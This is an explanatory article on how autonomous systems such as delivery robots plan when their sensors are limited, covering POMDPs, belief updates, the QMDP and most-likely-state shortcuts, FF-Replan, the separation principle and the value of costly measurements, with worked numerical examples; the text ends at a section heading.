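# Autonomous systems that ignore the limits of their sensors: how they fail and how to design against it

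## What a planner needs to know and what sensors can tell it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, planetary landers, warehouse robots and software agents that operate a computer. The part of the system that chooses actions by predicting their results is called the planner, and its predictions depend on the current state of the world. For example, driving forward brings a robot closer to its goal only if the door ahead is open. Many planners rely on the full-observability assumption, which treats the true state of the world as available at every step without using any resources. A deployed system has only its sensors to rely on, and these can be slow, resource-intensive, out of date or wrong.

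A delivery robot might have to carry a parcel to room 214 of an office building it has never entered. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a real robot on nearly this task. It had fifteen minutes to find a numbered room in one of two university buildings, each more than 80 metres long. The robot succeeded in seven of twelve trials when it could read signs and ask passers-by for directions, and in one when it could do neither. The sample is small, but the robot's body and navigation software were the same in both conditions, so the gap comes from what the robot could find out.

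### States, actions and rewards

The state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what the system's actions will do. For the delivery robot, that includes its position and heading, the layout of the corridors, which doors are open, the battery's charge and who is standing in the way. Wall colour is not part of the state unless the robot uses it to navigate. In robotics, the state may include both the map and the robot's position, and a robot can hardly ever know it precisely outside some limited cases (LaValle, 2006, *Sensors and Information Spaces*).

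An observation is the information about the state that the system receives from a sensor, a query or a person's report. Examples are a camera image of a door, a laser's distance reading and a stranger's remark that room 214 is the second door along.

Actions are the things the system can do: roll forward, turn, push a door, hand over the parcel, or stop and ask. In general, every action both changes the world and gathers information, so *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the standard introduction to the subject, does not sort actions into those two types. For example, stopping to ask also delays the delivery, and driving on may reveal a dead end if the system crashes into it.

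The planner compares courses of action by the rewards they bring. A reward is a number assigned to taking an action in a state, such as 100 for delivering the parcel and minus 1 for every second on the way. The planner tries to maximize the total reward it expects over the whole run, usually with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they come. With a factor of 0.99, a delivery worth 100 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 37 now. The factor can also represent a risk of interruption, because the expected total is the same if rewards are not discounted but each step has a 1% chance of ending the run.

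The planner produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A fixed list of moves would not be enough because the robot's wheels slip and its turns overshoot, and the list would have no actions for a robot that had left the expected path.

These pieces make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP can represent uncertainty about the result of an action. For example, a robot may reach the next junction nine times in ten and stall the tenth time. But an MDP assumes that the robot always knows its current state. In the words of Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". A planner that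 uses probabilities can therefore still rely on the full-observability assumption.

### Acting on a belief

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It keeps the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, but the system receives an observation instead of the state itself. The model specifies the probability of each possible observation given the action just taken and the resulting state. In Kaelbling and colleagues' office-building example, a corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and a T-junction like an L-junction.

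The simplest approach, acting only on the latest observation, would make the robot do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and an office building has many such places. The robot needs some memory, and the most useful form is a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state given all past actions and observations. If the system computes its belief correctly, nothing else in its history adds information about the present state. A POMDP policy therefore assigns actions to beliefs rather than to states, as an MDP policy does.

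Some planning rules use roughly just the most probable state instead of the full belief, which can hide how uncertain the robot is about where it is. Suppose the robot is almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If the planner keeps only the likelier floor, it loses the information that the robot could be on the other one, and so has no reason to send it to read the sign by the lift.

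### One update, with numbers

A robot updates its beliefs by a fixed calculation. The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robotics course page, teaches it with an example that also suits the delivery robot. A robot in front of a door starts with a probability of 0.5 that the door is open. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, whether the door is open or closed, and now reads "open". For each of the two states, the robot multiplies the old probability by the chance of an "open" reading in that state. It then divides each result by the sum of both, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

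| State of the door | Belief before | Chance of reading "open" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Closed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The result matches the sensor's accuracy only because the robot started from even odds. If a fire door is open one time in ten, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and the probability that it is open after the same reading is 0.31, so it is still probably closed.

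A second "open" reading at the original door would raise the belief from 0.8 to 0.94 if the errors in the two readings were independent. But glare that causes one wrong camera reading is likely to cause another a moment later, and when errors are correlated in this way, the second reading adds little.

Actions shift the belief too. If a push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open one open, then a push after the first reading raises the belief from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, before the robot has looked again. The general rule combines both steps. Write b(s) for the old belief in state s, T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observation o on arriving there. The new belief is

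b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all old states s, and the divisor is the overall probability of the observation.

Failing to see something is also evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three, which look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way. After the robot tries to move east twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square has risen from 0.33 to 0.74.

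All of this assumes that the error rates are right and the list of states is complete. Suppose the "door" is really a life-size photograph of a door, but the designers listed only "open" and "closed" as states. That possibility starts with a probability of zero, and no reading can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

### Closed worlds and open worlds

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) defines the closed-world assumption as the assumption that the planner's model is complete, so any fact absent from it is false. Under the open-world assumption, an absent fact is unknown, and the system must use its sensors to find out whether it is true. If the delivery robot's database lists three rooms on a corridor, a closed-world planner concludes that there is no fourth, while an open-world planner leaves the question open until the robot has driven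 the length of the corridor.

Some observations give a planner complete knowledge of a small part of the world. Golden and colleagues use the example of a program that, after listing all the files in a directory, knows that there are no others. This knowledge lasts only until something changes. In *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, Babaian and Schmolze describe a warehouse robot that may lift only boxes without fragile contents. The robot knows that only one marked box could hold anything fragile. After someone brings in a new container, the robot can rule out fragile contents everywhere except in the marked box and the new container.

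In open-world planning, the system must use its sensors to learn which objects exist. In *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues put a robot in a corridor with a planner whose model at first contained only the corridor's two ends. Each doorway the robot detected implied a room missing from the model, which might contain an injured person. In *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, Kiesel, Burns and colleagues estimate that a building of just 100 locations with ten victims has about 10^52 possible layouts and, for each layout, about 10^13 ways to place the victims. They also argue that open-world planning for a rescue robot in such a building goes beyond traditional POMDP representations, because the system does not know the objects or the relations among them.

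However, *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018) formulates such a problem as a POMDP in which the system is given the types of object and their properties in advance but may not know which objects exist. A belief can therefore cover an unknown number of rooms, as long as the model includes the concept of a room. The problem is harder when the model lacks the concept. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the true world to contain objects, properties and effects of actions that are missing from the robot's model. One of its household examples is a microwave whose "+" button adds an unknown amount of heating time.

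### Four ways an observation falls short

The delivery robot can run into four different limits on what it senses, and they call for different remedies.

Even an accurate measurement can take time or energy, or put the robot at risk. To read a small number plate beside a door, the robot has to leave its route, stop and point its camera, and each stop delays the parcel. On the robot that Talamadupula and colleagues used, most sensors took too many resources to run at every step, so a person or a program had to decide when to use them. Some measurements are also possible only for a limited time.

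An observation may be missing or outdated. For example, a cart may now block an entrance that was clear when someone drew the floor plan. *AVALON* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an indoor robot in this situation, with a user who reported the cart. That report is also an observation, and it becomes outdated when someone moves the cart. The robot's sensors can't detect some facts at all. A camera can show that a door is open, but not that the robot has permission to go through it.

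A sensor may give a false reading, or it may degrade. A glass door is an everyday cause of false readings. As Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlassGuard*, laser light can pass straight through the pane, leaving the barrier off the robot's map. A planner can notice a gap in its data, but a false "clear" looks exactly like a true one. Degradation is more gradual. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that a door is open, and dirt on the lens has cut its door sensor's accuracy from 80% to 60%. An "open" reading should then raise its belief that the door is open to only 0.6, but if it still uses the old accuracy figure, it will calculate 0.8. People can also give a robot false information. When Chandaka and colleagues analysed their robot's failures, the causes included wrong directions from passers-by and posters that the robot mistook for signs.

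Finally, a sensor may accurately record something that the system's model cannot represent. The robot pushes a box across a rug and leaves a dirty streak. Its camera records the streak, but the model classes the floor only as "free" or "blocked", and a soiled rug counts as free, so a better camera would not help. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the similar example of a scratch on a wall, which an agent may observe without any information that scratches are undesirable. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces one source of the problem to training in a simulator that omits things such as ambulances and fire trucks. Several real situations that call for different actions can then correspond to a single state in the model.

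Which limit applies depends on the system as much as on the obstacle. For example, a camera may capture the frame of a glass door clearly, but the system can still fail to recognize the door because its model has no category for transparent barriers.

### Why it matters whether an action can be undone

A wrong belief does no harm until the system acts on it, and the harm then depends largely on whether the system can undo the action. If the robot turns into the wrong corridor, it can turn round and lose only a minute, but if it hands the parcel to the wrong person, who walks off with it, discovering the mistake later won't bring the parcel back. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference for a rover at a Moon base. A false assumption before a reversible action wastes only time, but cargo locks in place once the rover has handed it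 over, and the rover cannot retrieve it.

Whether an action is reversible depends on whether the system can undo it with its own actions. A robot that marks a wall usually cannot repaint it, though a decorator can. Some actions, such as breaking a vase, are irreversible for anyone. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, since an action may be reversible only after a long or expensive recovery, as *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out. For example, if a robot rides the lift to the wrong floor just before the lift goes out of service for the night, it can still make its delivery but has to wait until morning.

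The two difficulties are worst in combination, when a planner can learn the state only by taking a step it cannot undo. Golden and colleagues illustrate this with an old short story in which a prisoner must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can find out which only by opening one.

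## How planners come to treat the state as known, and what follows

A planner that kept a full belief could properly compare the risk of opening a door now with what the prisoner would lose by finding out more first. Few planners do the whole calculation, because it grows very quickly with the size of the problem. In 1998 the exact method of Kaelbling and colleagues was impractical above about 15 states and 15 possible observations. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes a problem with a robot in a 20-room maze that three exact algorithms could not solve. Approximate methods now handle much larger problems, but planning still takes far less computation when the state is known. Designers therefore often plan as if the state were known, then adapt the result to a robot that has only a belief.

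A planner can also come to treat the state as known without anyone choosing that assumption. In many robots, one program estimates the position and passes a single best guess to the planner, which treats it as the state. *Why a New Framework*, a robotics project's web page, notes that model predictive control, a common method that re-optimizes a short stretch of future motion at every step, takes the current state as known and cannot represent what the robot can or cannot see. The older planners that Kaelbling and colleagues call classical need no sensor in their model, because they start from a known state, assume that the result of every action is certain, and calculate where the system must be.

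A policy that learns by imitating a planner can inherit the planner's assumption that the state is known. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) discusses policies that imitate a planner for the known-state problem. Because that planner is given the state, it never acts to gather information about it, so the policy has no such actions to copy.

### An example with two exits

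Suppose a robot must leave a room by one of two exits. One gives a reward of 10 and the other a reward of −100, and taking either ends the run. The robot can also look, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals for certain which exit is which, or wait, which gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. The discount factor is 0.95, and the robot assigns probability 0.51 to the left exit being the good one.

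The best plan is to look and then leave by the good exit. Looking gives a reward of −1 now and leaving gives a reward of 10 one step later, so the plan is worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5.

In the known-state version of the problem, the robot knows which exit is good, so it takes that exit at once and earns 10. Waiting a step first would earn 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and looking first would earn 8.5. The table gives these known-state values, their average at a belief of 0.51, and each action's actual value if the robot follows the best plan afterwards.

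| Action | Value if left is good | Value if right is good | Average at belief 0.51 | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left exit | 10 | −100 | −43.9 | −43.9 |
| Take the right exit | −100 | 10 | −46.1 | −46.1 |
| Look | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 |

Only the average for waiting is wrong. The correct value is 0.95 × 8.5, or about 8.1, because the robot still has to look afterwards, which reduces its reward.

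### Acting on the most likely state

In the simplest shortcut, the planner picks the most probable state in its belief and takes the action that would be best if that state were certain. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021) lists this shortcut among several rules for steering a mobile robot around an office.

In the example, the most likely state is "left is good", and the best action in that state is to take the left exit. The robot therefore takes it, with an expected value of 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 100 = −43.9. The rule would choose the same action at a belief of 0.99, because it picks the most likely state and ignores how likely that state is. Taking the left exit breaks even at a belief of about 0.91 and beats looking only above about 0.986, so the rule makes the robot leave too early at every belief between 0.5 and 0.986.

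Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, construct a case in which an action can lead to any of N states, and one of them is very slightly more likely than the rest. With a hundred such states, the planner plans as if it were certain of a state that has little more than a 1% chance of being the true one. Adding states to such an example can make the estimated value of an action as wrong as desired.

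The rule can also fail when every choice is equally good in the most likely state. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) gives an example in which a scheduler decides which zone to monitor for automated vehicles. The most likely state is that all of them are in zone 3, which no camera covers. The scheduler treats this as certain, so its options rank equally and it may pick zone 1, even though any vehicle outside zone 3 is more likely to be in the adjacent zone 2 or 4.

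A voting rule uses more of the belief. It scores each action by the total probability of the states in which that action is best. In the two-exit example, the left exit scores 0.51 and the right exit 0.49. Looking scores zero because it is not the best action in either state, so the robot again takes the left exit, with an expected loss of 43.9. The rule ignores the size of the loss when the chosen action is wrong, which here is 100.

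### Averaging over the belief

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed a rule that does take the stakes into account. Researchers call it QMDP, after the letter Q for the value of an action in a state and the MDP that supplies those values. The planner first solves the known-state problem:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

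where R(s, a) is the reward, γ the discount factor, T(s, a, s′) the probability of reaching s′, and V(s′) the value of acting as well as possible from s′ on, with the state known throughout. It then averages Q(s, a) over the belief for each action and takes the action with the highest average.

The rule accounts for the robot's current uncertainty, so it avoids the reckless exit, which it correctly values at −43.9. The error is in V(s′), which is calculated as if the robot will know its state from the next step onwards. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes this as all partial observability disappearing after a single step. More information cannot make a robot do worse, so the resulting values are never too low, but they may be much too high.

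In the example, QMDP assigns a value of 9.5 to waiting and 8.5 to looking. Waiting carries no penalty, and QMDP values it as if it would reveal the state, which only looking can do. The robot therefore waits and learns nothing, so its belief is still 0.51 at the next step. The calculation then gives the same result, so the robot waits for ever and receives no reward.

More confidence helps little. At a belief of 0.99, taking the left exit is worth 8.9, and the best plan is to leave without looking. But QMDP still values waiting at 9.5, so the robot stays until the belief passes about 0.995. A small penalty for waiting does not help either. If the penalty is 0.5 per wait, QMDP values waiting at 9.0, which is still more than looking, and the robot accumulates a discounted penalty of 10 without ever leaving the room. The robot starts to look only when the penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty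 for looking.

One remedy is to account for uncertainty about the state in the first few steps and apply the QMDP values only after them. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* found that one such step tended to improve the robot's performance in the 20-room maze, though it made each decision slower. The two-exit example needs three steps. With two, the calculated value of waiting is still about 8.6, just above the 8.5 for looking. With three, it falls to about 8.1, and the robot looks. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the planner needs eleven steps, because putting off the look then lowers the calculated value by less.

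### Why QMDP sometimes looks

Some accounts go further and claim that QMDP never gathers information. Arora and colleagues say this about the tiger problem, a well-known test with the same structure as the prisoner's choice. In their version, opening one door gives a reward of 100, and opening the other, which has the tiger behind it, gives nothing. Listening reduces the reward by 1 and reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that known-state methods, including QMDP, will open a door at random.

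That conclusion does not follow from QMDP's rule. With even odds, opening either door has an average value of 50, while listening has a value of −1 + 100 = 99, so the robot listens. More generally, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* notes in a footnote that QMDP can choose to investigate even where a planner that knew the state never would.

The rule can work well in the older version of the problem, from Kaelbling and colleagues. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and is right only 85% of the time. After a door opens, the tiger moves at random to one of the two doors. The best long-run plan is to keep listening until the robot has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. QMDP gives the same plan, because it opens a door once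 its belief about the tiger's position passes 0.9, and the belief is 0.85 after one reading and 0.97 after two that agree. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the best plan requires a lead of five, while QMDP opens a door at a lead of four, with a belief of 0.92.

QMDP listens here because it assumes the state will be known at the next step, and listening carries the smallest penalty in the meantime. The two-exit example adds an option to wait without penalty, so QMDP stops looking. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as incidental. A designer who tests such a planner only on tasks without a penalty-free wait could easily conclude that it gathers information when it needs to.

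Arora and colleagues' formal result still holds for planners that choose only among actions that would be best in some state if that state were known. The most-likely-state rule and the voting rule both do this. If an action's only benefit is information, and that information is worth more than the reward the action gives up, such a planner will never choose the action and will lose at least the difference.

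QMDP also fails in their second example. A drone searches nine squares for a car and receives a reward of 100 for reaching it. The penalty is 1 for moving to a neighbouring square and 2 for climbing to see all nine squares. QMDP assumes that the drone will know where the car is after either action, so it scores climbing as staying in place with a larger penalty than moving.

The reckless exit and the endless wait therefore both come from assuming away uncertainty about the state. The most-likely-state rule assumes that the robot knows the state now, so exiting appears to carry no risk. QMDP assumes that the robot will know the state after one step, so looking appears to have no benefit. A robot that stands still at a junction is thus not necessarily being cautious, and making its planner more reluctant to act will not make the robot look.

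### Planning for one outcome and replanning after surprises

A third shortcut treats the results of actions as certain. The best-known example is *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), which won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004. It replaces every action that has several possible results with one or more actions that each have a single certain result. It then passes the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, and carries out the plan that FF returns. If an action leads to an unexpected state, FF-Replan plans again from that state.

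The version that won keeps only the most likely result of each action. A later version makes a separate action out of every possible result, so the planner can act as if it could choose which result occurs. If a push opens a door one time in ten, the later version can assume that a push always opens it.

FF-Replan was built for problems in which only the results of actions are uncertain. The competition's server sent it the true state at the start and after every action. In the two-exit example, that message would have revealed the good exit and so removed the problem. Without the message, a designer could treat the position of the good exit as another chance result of an action. The winning version would then assume the left exit leads to the reward and take it, for an expected loss of 43.9. The later version could assume success at either exit, and might even take the one on the right.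 Either way, the run ends before the robot can replan.

Replanning can fail in the same way when the state is fully known. The 2018 blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarizes work by Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux on when this happens. In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely result treats the climb as certain to succeed and chooses it because it is shorter.

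Little and Thiébaux identified the conditions that such problems share. There must be more than one route to the goal, and the planner's choice must affect which one it takes. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached, and some action on a route to the goal must carry a higher risk of ending there than an available alternative. If any of these conditions is missing, a replanner does no worse by ignoring the probabilities. In the roof example, penalizing unlikely results in the simplified problem is enough to make the planner call for help, but that correction is not enough for many other problems.

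FF-Replan's competition results depended heavily on whether a task had dead ends. In one task, every drive carried a small chance of a flat tyre, and only one of the two roads to the goal had spare tyres along the way. A car with a flat and no spare was stuck for good. FF-Replan ignored the chance of a flat and reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while another planner succeeded in all 30. In a second, similar task, the car could call for a spare at a price. FF-Replan again ignored the chance of a flat, but it reached the goal in all 30 trials because a flat no longer left the car stuck.

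### When acting on the best estimate is optimal

The full-observability assumption is better justified than these failures suggest. For one important class of problems, control theorists have proved that a system loses nothing by estimating the state first and then acting as if the estimate were true. Engineers call this the separation principle, because they can design the estimator and the controller separately and still get the best possible system.

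Suppose a drone wants to fly along a line. It is x metres away from the line, and a command moves it sideways by u metres. The cost is the square of the distance that remains, (x + u)². The drone does not know x, but its belief has mean m and variance v, where the variance measures how widely the belief is spread. The expected cost is then

(m + u)² + v.

The best command is u = −m, the same as if x were certain to equal m. The uncertainty adds v to the cost whatever the command.

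In this class of problems, the drone cannot improve its later estimates by moving differently, so it has no reason to move to gather information, even when it plans over many steps. If the belief has a variance of 4 before a reading and the sensor's error also has a variance of 4, the belief has a variance of 2 afterwards, wherever the drone has flown and whatever the sensor reads. An engineer could therefore calculate the whole sequence of variances before take-off.

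The proof covers systems with linear motion, linear sensors, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Linear motion means the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, plus noise. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve. Under these conditions the estimator is a Kalman filter, a standard method that updates the mean and variance with each reading. The table lists the conditions and how each can fail in use.

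| Condition | Why the proof needs it | How deployment can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear motion | Commands shift the estimate without changing its error | A wheel slips on some floors, or a gripper either catches or misses |
| Linear sensors, with noise that does not depend on state or action | No movement can make the readings more informative | A camera reads a door number only from nearby |
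| Quadratic costs | Uncertainty adds a fixed amount to the cost | One mistake ends the run, as at the bad exit |
| Unrestricted commands | The controller can always apply the ideal correction | Motors have limits, and walls block the way |
| A correct model of motion and noise | The estimator computes the right mean and variance | Dirt on a lens makes the real errors larger than the model's |
| Readings on a schedule that no action changes, at no extra cost | The system never has to decide whether to measure | A measurement takes time or energy, so the system must choose when to make one |

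Acting on the mean of the belief is still optimal when the noise is not Gaussian, as long as the other conditions hold. However, a Kalman filter may no longer compute that mean exactly.

A planner should account for the uncertainty in its position estimate when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose a drone estimates that it is 3 metres to the left of its planned line, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and there is a wall 1 metre to the right of the line. If it moves 3 metres to the right, it has a 16% chance of hitting the wall. If it aims 1 metre short of the line instead, the chance falls to about 2%. The estimate is the same in both cases, but the second command accepts a slightly crooked path to make a far more serious crash less likely.

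Robots that carry their own cameras routinely violate the condition on sensors. As *Why a New Framework* explains, such a robot needs information to move safely but has to move to get it, so its commands determine how much it will know. If engineers design the estimator and the controller separately, each may work well while the robot never turns its camera towards the obstacle.

The separation principle applies best to a machine's inner control loops, such as the one that holds a drone level using continuously running motion sensors. In these loops, motion is nearly linear for small corrections, and errors are small and frequent. The principle does not cover tasks such as choosing an exit, handing over a parcel or deciding whether to inspect a doorway.

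### When replanning is enough

The best defence of replanners is their record. A quick plan that ignores some risks can beat a careful one that the planner never finishes. Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version of FF-Replan on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered, and it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine types of problem. In a 2004 task with dead ends, where blocks could explode and destroy the table, the two versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in only 3 and 5 of 30 trials, but no other planner reached it, including those that reasoned about probabilities.

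Yoon and colleagues did not take this as proof that probabilities are unimportant, because most of the competition's problems did little to test how a planner handles chance. They also tried a modest improvement, which simulated each possible first action many times, let FF-Replan continue from there, and compared the average results. It did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on the 2006 version of the exploding blocks problem.

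Replanning works this well only under certain conditions. The system must detect unexpected events soon after they happen. In the competition it always did, because the server returned the true state after every action. A delivery robot that drops its parcel without detecting the loss will carry on with its old plan. The system must also have enough time to make a new plan, and it must be able to reach its goal from wherever the mistake has left it without using more resources than the task allows.

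Some replanners work with incomplete knowledge. They assume values for the unknown facts, plan with those values, and replan when a sensor reading contradicts them. According to Huang and colleagues, the guarantees for two well-known such planners, the K-replanner and SDR, depend on accurate initial beliefs, actions with deterministic effects, and a world without dead ends. Both are more cautious than FF-Replan because they carry out an action only after verifying that its preconditions hold.

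*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes a model that satisfies the last of these conditions by definition. An agent crosses a grid of sixteen squares, some of which contain monsters that it can detect only by their smell from an adjacent square. The rules allow a move only into a safe square, so the agent can never meet a monster, and the problem has no dead ends. Nothing enforces such a rule in a real building. A robot whose map wrongly marks a stairwell as floor can drive into it, so the problem does have a dead end.

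Huang and colleagues found that work at a Moon base breaks all three conditions. The inventory may list a spare part that no longer works. Attempts to grasp an object or reset a tripped breaker can fail. If the rover removes a module from a unit that is still powered, it permanently damages a connector. Sensing also takes time, and any question to Earth must be sent before Earth sets. In their simulations, FF-Replan acted on unverified assumptions, which led to a hazardous action in 7% of trials.

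A warehouse robot that can back out of a blocked aisle meets the conditions much better. Checking every aisle in advance could easily take longer than backing out of the few that are blocked, so planning as if the state were known may well be the right choice.

### When the information arrives anyway

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that known-state methods, which include QMDP, work well when the actions that earn rewards also bring the information the system needs. A delivery robot driving along a corridor to room 214 passes other room numbers on the way. If its camera can read them as it moves, the planner's assumption that the robot will soon know its location is nearly true, even though the planner never seeks information. This no longer holds when the number plates are too small to read in passing, because stopping to read one delays the robot and earns no reward in itself.

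QMDP's assumption that uncertainty vanishes after one step is true, and the rule is optimal, when the system observes its full state without error after every action and loses no reward by doing so. Krale and colleagues use this fact to bound the loss when each measurement reduces the reward. A system that chooses its actions by QMDP and takes a perfect measurement at every step falls short of the best plan by at most the discounted sum of those reductions. If each measurement subtracts 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, a robot that runs indefinitely could lose up to 20, twice the value of the good exit. The guarantee no longer holds if measurements are imperfect or sometimes unavailable, because the robot may then not know its state even after taking every reading it can.

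## What a measurement costs and what it is worth

A robot that measures at every step always knows its state, but it may lose more reward by measuring than it gains from the knowledge. If it never measures, it avoids that loss but gradually loses track of where it is. The best policy is often to measure at only some steps, so the planner needs a way to compare the reward lost by taking a measurement with what the robot would gain from the result.

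### A model that puts a price on looking

*Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) models this choice as an action-contingent noiselessly observable MDP, or ACNO-MDP. It keeps the states, rewards and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but at each step the system chooses both a control action, such as rolling forward, and whether to measure. If it measures, it learns its new state exactly and its reward falls by an amount c. If it doesn't, it receives an empty observation and keeps the full reward.

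A measurement makes the robot certain of its state. Without one, the robot can only predict its state from its previous belief and the transition probabilities. For example, a robot might reach the next junction nine times in ten and otherwise stall. If it starts from a known junction and doesn't measure, it can be 90% sure of its position after one drive, but only 59% sure after five.

Nam and colleagues had clinicians and phones in mind as much as robots. A clinician in intensive care has to decide when a laboratory test justifies its cost to the patient and the hospital, and a phone app needs a rule for when to switch on sensors that drain the battery. In all these cases, the cost comes from using the sensor rather than buying it.

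The model assumes that a measurement is always correct, reveals the whole state and leaves the world unchanged, and that the system knows in advance how much reward it will lose by measuring. These are strong simplifications, but they make learning much easier. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. This is very hard in a general POMDP, because the system may never find out for certain which states it passed through. In an ACNO-MDP, it can find out by giving up some reward to take a measurement.

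Nam and colleagues' main method, observe-then-plan, uses this. It measures at every step for a fixed number of practice runs, estimates the transition probabilities, and passes them to a general POMDP planner, which determines when measuring is worthwhile. They proved an upper limit on the number of runs in which the system does clearly worse than the best policy. This limit grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states can multiply it by 32.

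Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, relaxed the assumption that a measurement always succeeds. In their model, each action has its own probability of revealing the resulting state. If driving past a door lets the camera read the number one time in five, the robot needs five passes on average. The robot learns nothing between observations, so it can choose a sequence of actions to follow until the next observation. For a class of problems with a linear structure, they proved that a system can learn at the same rate as one that sees every state. They measured its learning against the best policy under the same limits on observation, and that policy may still earn much less reward than a robot that sees everything.

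### The value of one measurement

Suppose the robot has belief b and has already chosen its next control action, a, which will leave it with a new belief b′. It receives the reward for that action whether or not it measures, so the reward drops out of the comparison. What remains is the difference between continuing with knowledge of the new state and continuing with only the belief. Krale and colleagues call this difference, minus the price, the measuring value:

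MV(b, a) = γ × [Σ b′(s′) V(s′) − V(b′)] − c.

γ is the discount factor, V(s′) is the value of continuing when the robot knows it is in state s′, and V(b′) is the value of continuing on the belief alone. The sum runs over all the states the robot might now be in. The robot should measure when the result is zero or more.

In Krale and colleagues' example, the system will be in one of two states, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Each state has its own correct action, which earns a reward of 1, and the other action earns nothing. A delivery robot would face this choice if it were 80% sure that room 214 was the left-hand of two doors. Acting on the belief earns 0.8 on average. If the robot measures first, it always picks the correct door and earns 1 − c, where c is the reward deducted for measuring. With no discounting, the measuring value is 0.2 − c, so measuring is worthwhile if c is at most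 0.2.

Reducing uncertainty is valuable only if it could change what the system does. Suppose a robot can't tell whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh, but on both floors it has to turn left out of the lift and drive to the end of the corridor. Reading the floor sign would not change what it does, so the reading has no value until the two routes diverge.

The value of a measurement depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose delivering the parcel to the wrong person loses 20 instead of earning nothing, and the robot is 99% sure of the door. Acting on the belief is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, and knowing the door is worth 1. Measuring first therefore adds 0.21, slightly more than it did when the robot was only 80% sure but a wrong delivery lost nothing.

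The value of a measurement also depends on what the system can do after a bad result. Krale and colleagues turned their example into a test task in which the system can go back to the start and try again. An attempt leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and the system cannot tell them apart without measuring. Finishing in the good state earns a reward of 1, and finishing in the bad state earns nothing.

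If the system never measures, it finishes after one attempt and earns 0.8 on average. If it measures after each attempt, it can go back after every bad one and always finish in the good state. This takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 attempts, each with a measurement, so it earns 1 − 1.25c on average. Measuring therefore does at least as well as not measuring only if c is at most 0.16. The limit is lower than 0.2 because a bad reading no longer leads straight to a reward of 1 but back to the start, which is worth 0.8, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

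### Why an early method stopped measuring

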